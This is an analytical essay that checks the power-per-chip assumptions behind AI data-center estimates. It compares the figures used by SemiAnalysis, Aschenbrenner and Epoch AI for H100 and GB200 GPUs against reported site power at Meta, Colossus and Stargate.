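SemiAnalysis's description of 1.37 kW as facility power is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. At a PUE of 1.1, 1,370 W of facility power leaves 1,245 W for IT equipment, which is less than each GPU's 1,275 W share of a DGX server before any network or storage. The training estimates that Patel and Nishball published in August 2025 imply about 1.8 kW of facility power and 1,330–1,370 W of IT power per H100, so the 1.37 kW may be IT power mislabeled as facility power. It could also be a correct facility figure for HGX servers with a lower power rating than the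 DGX. SemiAnalysis gives no breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

### Aschenbrenner's 1 kW

Aschenbrenner starts from the H100's 700 W, notes that a data center also needs power for "cooling, networking, storage", and cites SemiAnalysis for a total of about 1,400 W. But SemiAnalysis's figure excludes cooling. Including it would raise the total to 1,736 W at a PUE of 1.25.

He then rounds down to 1 kW per H100-equivalent for his forecast of the largest training clusters:

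| Year | H100-equivalents | Aschenbrenner's power | At 1.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 14 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 140 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | 14 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | 140 GW |

The choice of power per chip matters most in the last row. Aschenbrenner calculates that a 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh), compared with annual American electricity production of about 4,250 TWh. That share is 21%, but it would be 29% at 1.4 kW per chip and 36% at 1,736 W.

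Aschenbrenner uses the lower figure because he expects later chips to do more arithmetic per watt. He expects these gains to be limited once chips use the lowest workable numerical precision, and he calls the whole table a rough calculation. If efficiency improved unexpectedly fast, he would expect companies to use the same power to do more computing.

This reasoning cannot apply to the 2024 row, because that year's large clusters used actual H100s, and 100 MW is well below even the IT power those clusters need.

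### Testing 1 kW on a GB200

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of computing performance, so the power it requires depends on which chip supplies it. Epoch AI defines it by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion for the H100, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that most training does not use. Epoch AI therefore halves the figure to 1,979 trillion.

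The GB200 NVL72 is a rack from the Nvidia generation after the H100, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, SemiAnalysis lists 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each GPU, so one GPU counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Each GPU has a TDP of 1,200 W and an all-in power of 1.87 kW. Dividing 1.87 kW by 2.53 gives 0.74 kW per H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI's factors give a higher result. For systems like this one, Epoch AI multiplies TDP by 1.74 to get IT power, which gives 2,088 W per GPU, or 826 W per H100-equivalent. Facility power per H100-equivalent is then 992 W at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 1,157 W at 1.4.

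Aschenbrenner's assumption is therefore reasonable for a site full of GB200s but too low for H100s. It could be too high for 2030. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the arithmetic GPUs can do per watt had grown by about 28% a year since 2010. At that rate, chips would be about four times as efficient by 2030. Starting from 1,700 W, 100 million H100-equivalents would then need about 43 GW, less than half of Aschenbrenner's figure.

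The GB300, which followed the GB200, does not fit that trend when only 8-bit arithmetic is counted. SemiAnalysis lists it at the same 5,000 trillion operations per second as the GB200 but at 2.12 kW all-in, or 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent. Nvidia instead made it 50% faster in a 4-bit format. A conversion based on 8-bit performance leaves out that gain, which matters more for running models than for training them.

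### Epoch AI's factors

Epoch AI's results differ because it has changed both what it counts as overhead and which PUE it applies.

| Use | Server overhead | Cluster overhead | PUE | Power per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters dataset | 1.82 | None | 1.14 | 1,452 W |
| August 2024 analysis | 1.97 for both | (combined) | 1.2 | 1,654 W, rounded up to 1,700 W |
| Largest cloud companies' sites | 1.82 | 1.14 | 1.2 | 1,744 W |
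| Other sites | 1.82 | 1.14 | 1.4 | 2,035 W |

The GPU clusters dataset gives the lowest result. Epoch AI says its factor of 1.82 covers processors, network switches and storage, but derives it from the specifications of a DGX server. Those specifications exclude the 114 W per GPU used by the rest of a SuperPOD, which would raise the result to about 1,580 W. Epoch AI also describes the total as peak power, but uses LBNL's PUE of 1.14, which is a yearly average. Using a peak PUE of 1.2 as well would raise the result to about 1,670 W.

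That is close to the August 2024 figure, which includes the whole SuperPOD. Epoch AI used 1,700 W per GPU to estimate that the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B required 27 MW of capacity. Rounding up accounts for less than 1 MW of this.

In its current data center method, Epoch AI sets cluster overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72. The SuperPOD's own ratio is 1.09, so the newer factor adds about 65 W of IT power per H100. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2 has a much larger effect, adding 29 MW for 100,000 H100s.

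Both Epoch AI methods use the number 1.14, but it is a PUE in the GPU clusters dataset and the ratio of IT power to server power in the data center method. The figure of about 1,450 W per H100 therefore covers the whole facility in the first method and only the IT equipment in the second. Treating the second figure as facility power would leave out all of the cooling.

Epoch AI uses a simpler factor of 2.5 times TDP, taken from GB200 systems, to estimate the power needed by all AI chips sold. This is close to the 2.44 that results from multiplying those systems' 1.74 times TDP by a peak PUE of 1.4. The same calculation gives 2.9 times TDP for an H100, so the simpler factor is about 14% too low for H100s in rented space. The difference matters less for a total that includes many newer chips.

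### Comparison with real sites

Power figures for actual H100 sites tend to be lower than Epoch AI's current factors predict. These figures are weak evidence, because companies announce round numbers and often don't make clear what the figures include.

Meta's cluster of 24,000 H100s has about 30 MW of IT power, or 1,250 W per GPU. This is 10% below SemiAnalysis's 1,389 W, 14% below Epoch AI's 1,454 W, and slightly below one GPU's share of a DGX server's rated power. Meta designs its own servers around Nvidia's HGX board, so the DGX rating may not apply to them.

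EPRI's figure of 150 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, probably includes cooling. Epoch AI's factors would give 174 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2 and 203 MW with 1.4. SemiAnalysis's 139 MW of IT power would be consistent with EPRI's figure only if cooling and losses added no more than 8%.

The site later grew to about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, at about 300 MW. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. SemiAnalysis lists the same 700 W TDP and 1.37 kW all-in power for it in *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, so one factor can cover both chips.

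| Method | Predicted power for Colossus 1 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's all-in figures | 330 MW |
| Epoch AI, IT power only | 353 MW |
| Epoch AI, facility at peak PUE 1.2 | 424 MW |
| Epoch AI, facility at peak PUE 1.4 | 495 MW |

All four predictions are above 300 MW, whichever boundary that number describes. Servers that draw less than their rating could explain much of the gap. Measurements of H100 servers suggest roughly 1,100 W of IT power per GPU during demanding training. At that rate, the H100s and H200s would use 220 MW. With another 56 MW for the GB200s, 24 MW of the 300 MW would remain for cooling and losses, or 9% of the IT power. Overhead that low is possible at an efficient site but would leave little margin on a hot day.

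SemiAnalysis's all-in figure is the closest, at 10% too high, so 1.4 kW may be a fair estimate of facility power for an operator that runs efficient servers and buys little spare capacity.

Epoch AI has also tested its estimates by working out a building's cooling capacity from satellite images. It identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the fans and converts the result to IT power. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, such as estimates from the number of chips. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A site's power can therefore be uncertain by more than a third, even with good documents and images.

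### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips at a site, Epoch AI divides IT power by the power of one chip and its share of the other equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (TDP × server overhead × cluster overhead)

If only the facility's power is known, an analyst has to divide it by the peak PUE first. The results for 100 MW, using Epoch AI's factors, are:

| What the 100 MW covers | H100s | GB200 GPUs | H100-equivalents from the GB200s |
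|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 68,800 | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| Facility, peak PUE 1.2 | 57,300 | 39,900 | 100,800 |
| Facility, peak PUE 1.4 | 49,100 | 34,200 | 86,400 |

Using an H100 factor for newer chips overestimates the number of GPUs at a site and can underestimate its computing performance. Dividing 100 MW of IT power by 1.4 kW gives 71,400 chips. If the site holds GB200s, that is 49% more GPUs than it can power. Reading the 71,400 as H100-equivalents, however, underestimates the site's performance by 41%.

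When the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the chips that the company owned at the time, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that people who report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, so reading the phrase literally would double the estimate.

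Doubling the TDP, the other common form of the H100 shortcut, overestimates the power of newer chips. SemiAnalysis's all-in figures show why:

| Chip | TDP | All-in power | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,370 W | 670 W | 1.96 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 1,870 W | 670 W | 1.56 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2,120 W | 720 W | 1.51 |

Power for everything except the chip has stayed at about 700 W while the chip's own power has doubled. Twice the TDP would be 2,400 W for a GB200 and 2,800 W for a GB300, 28% and 32% above SemiAnalysis's figures.
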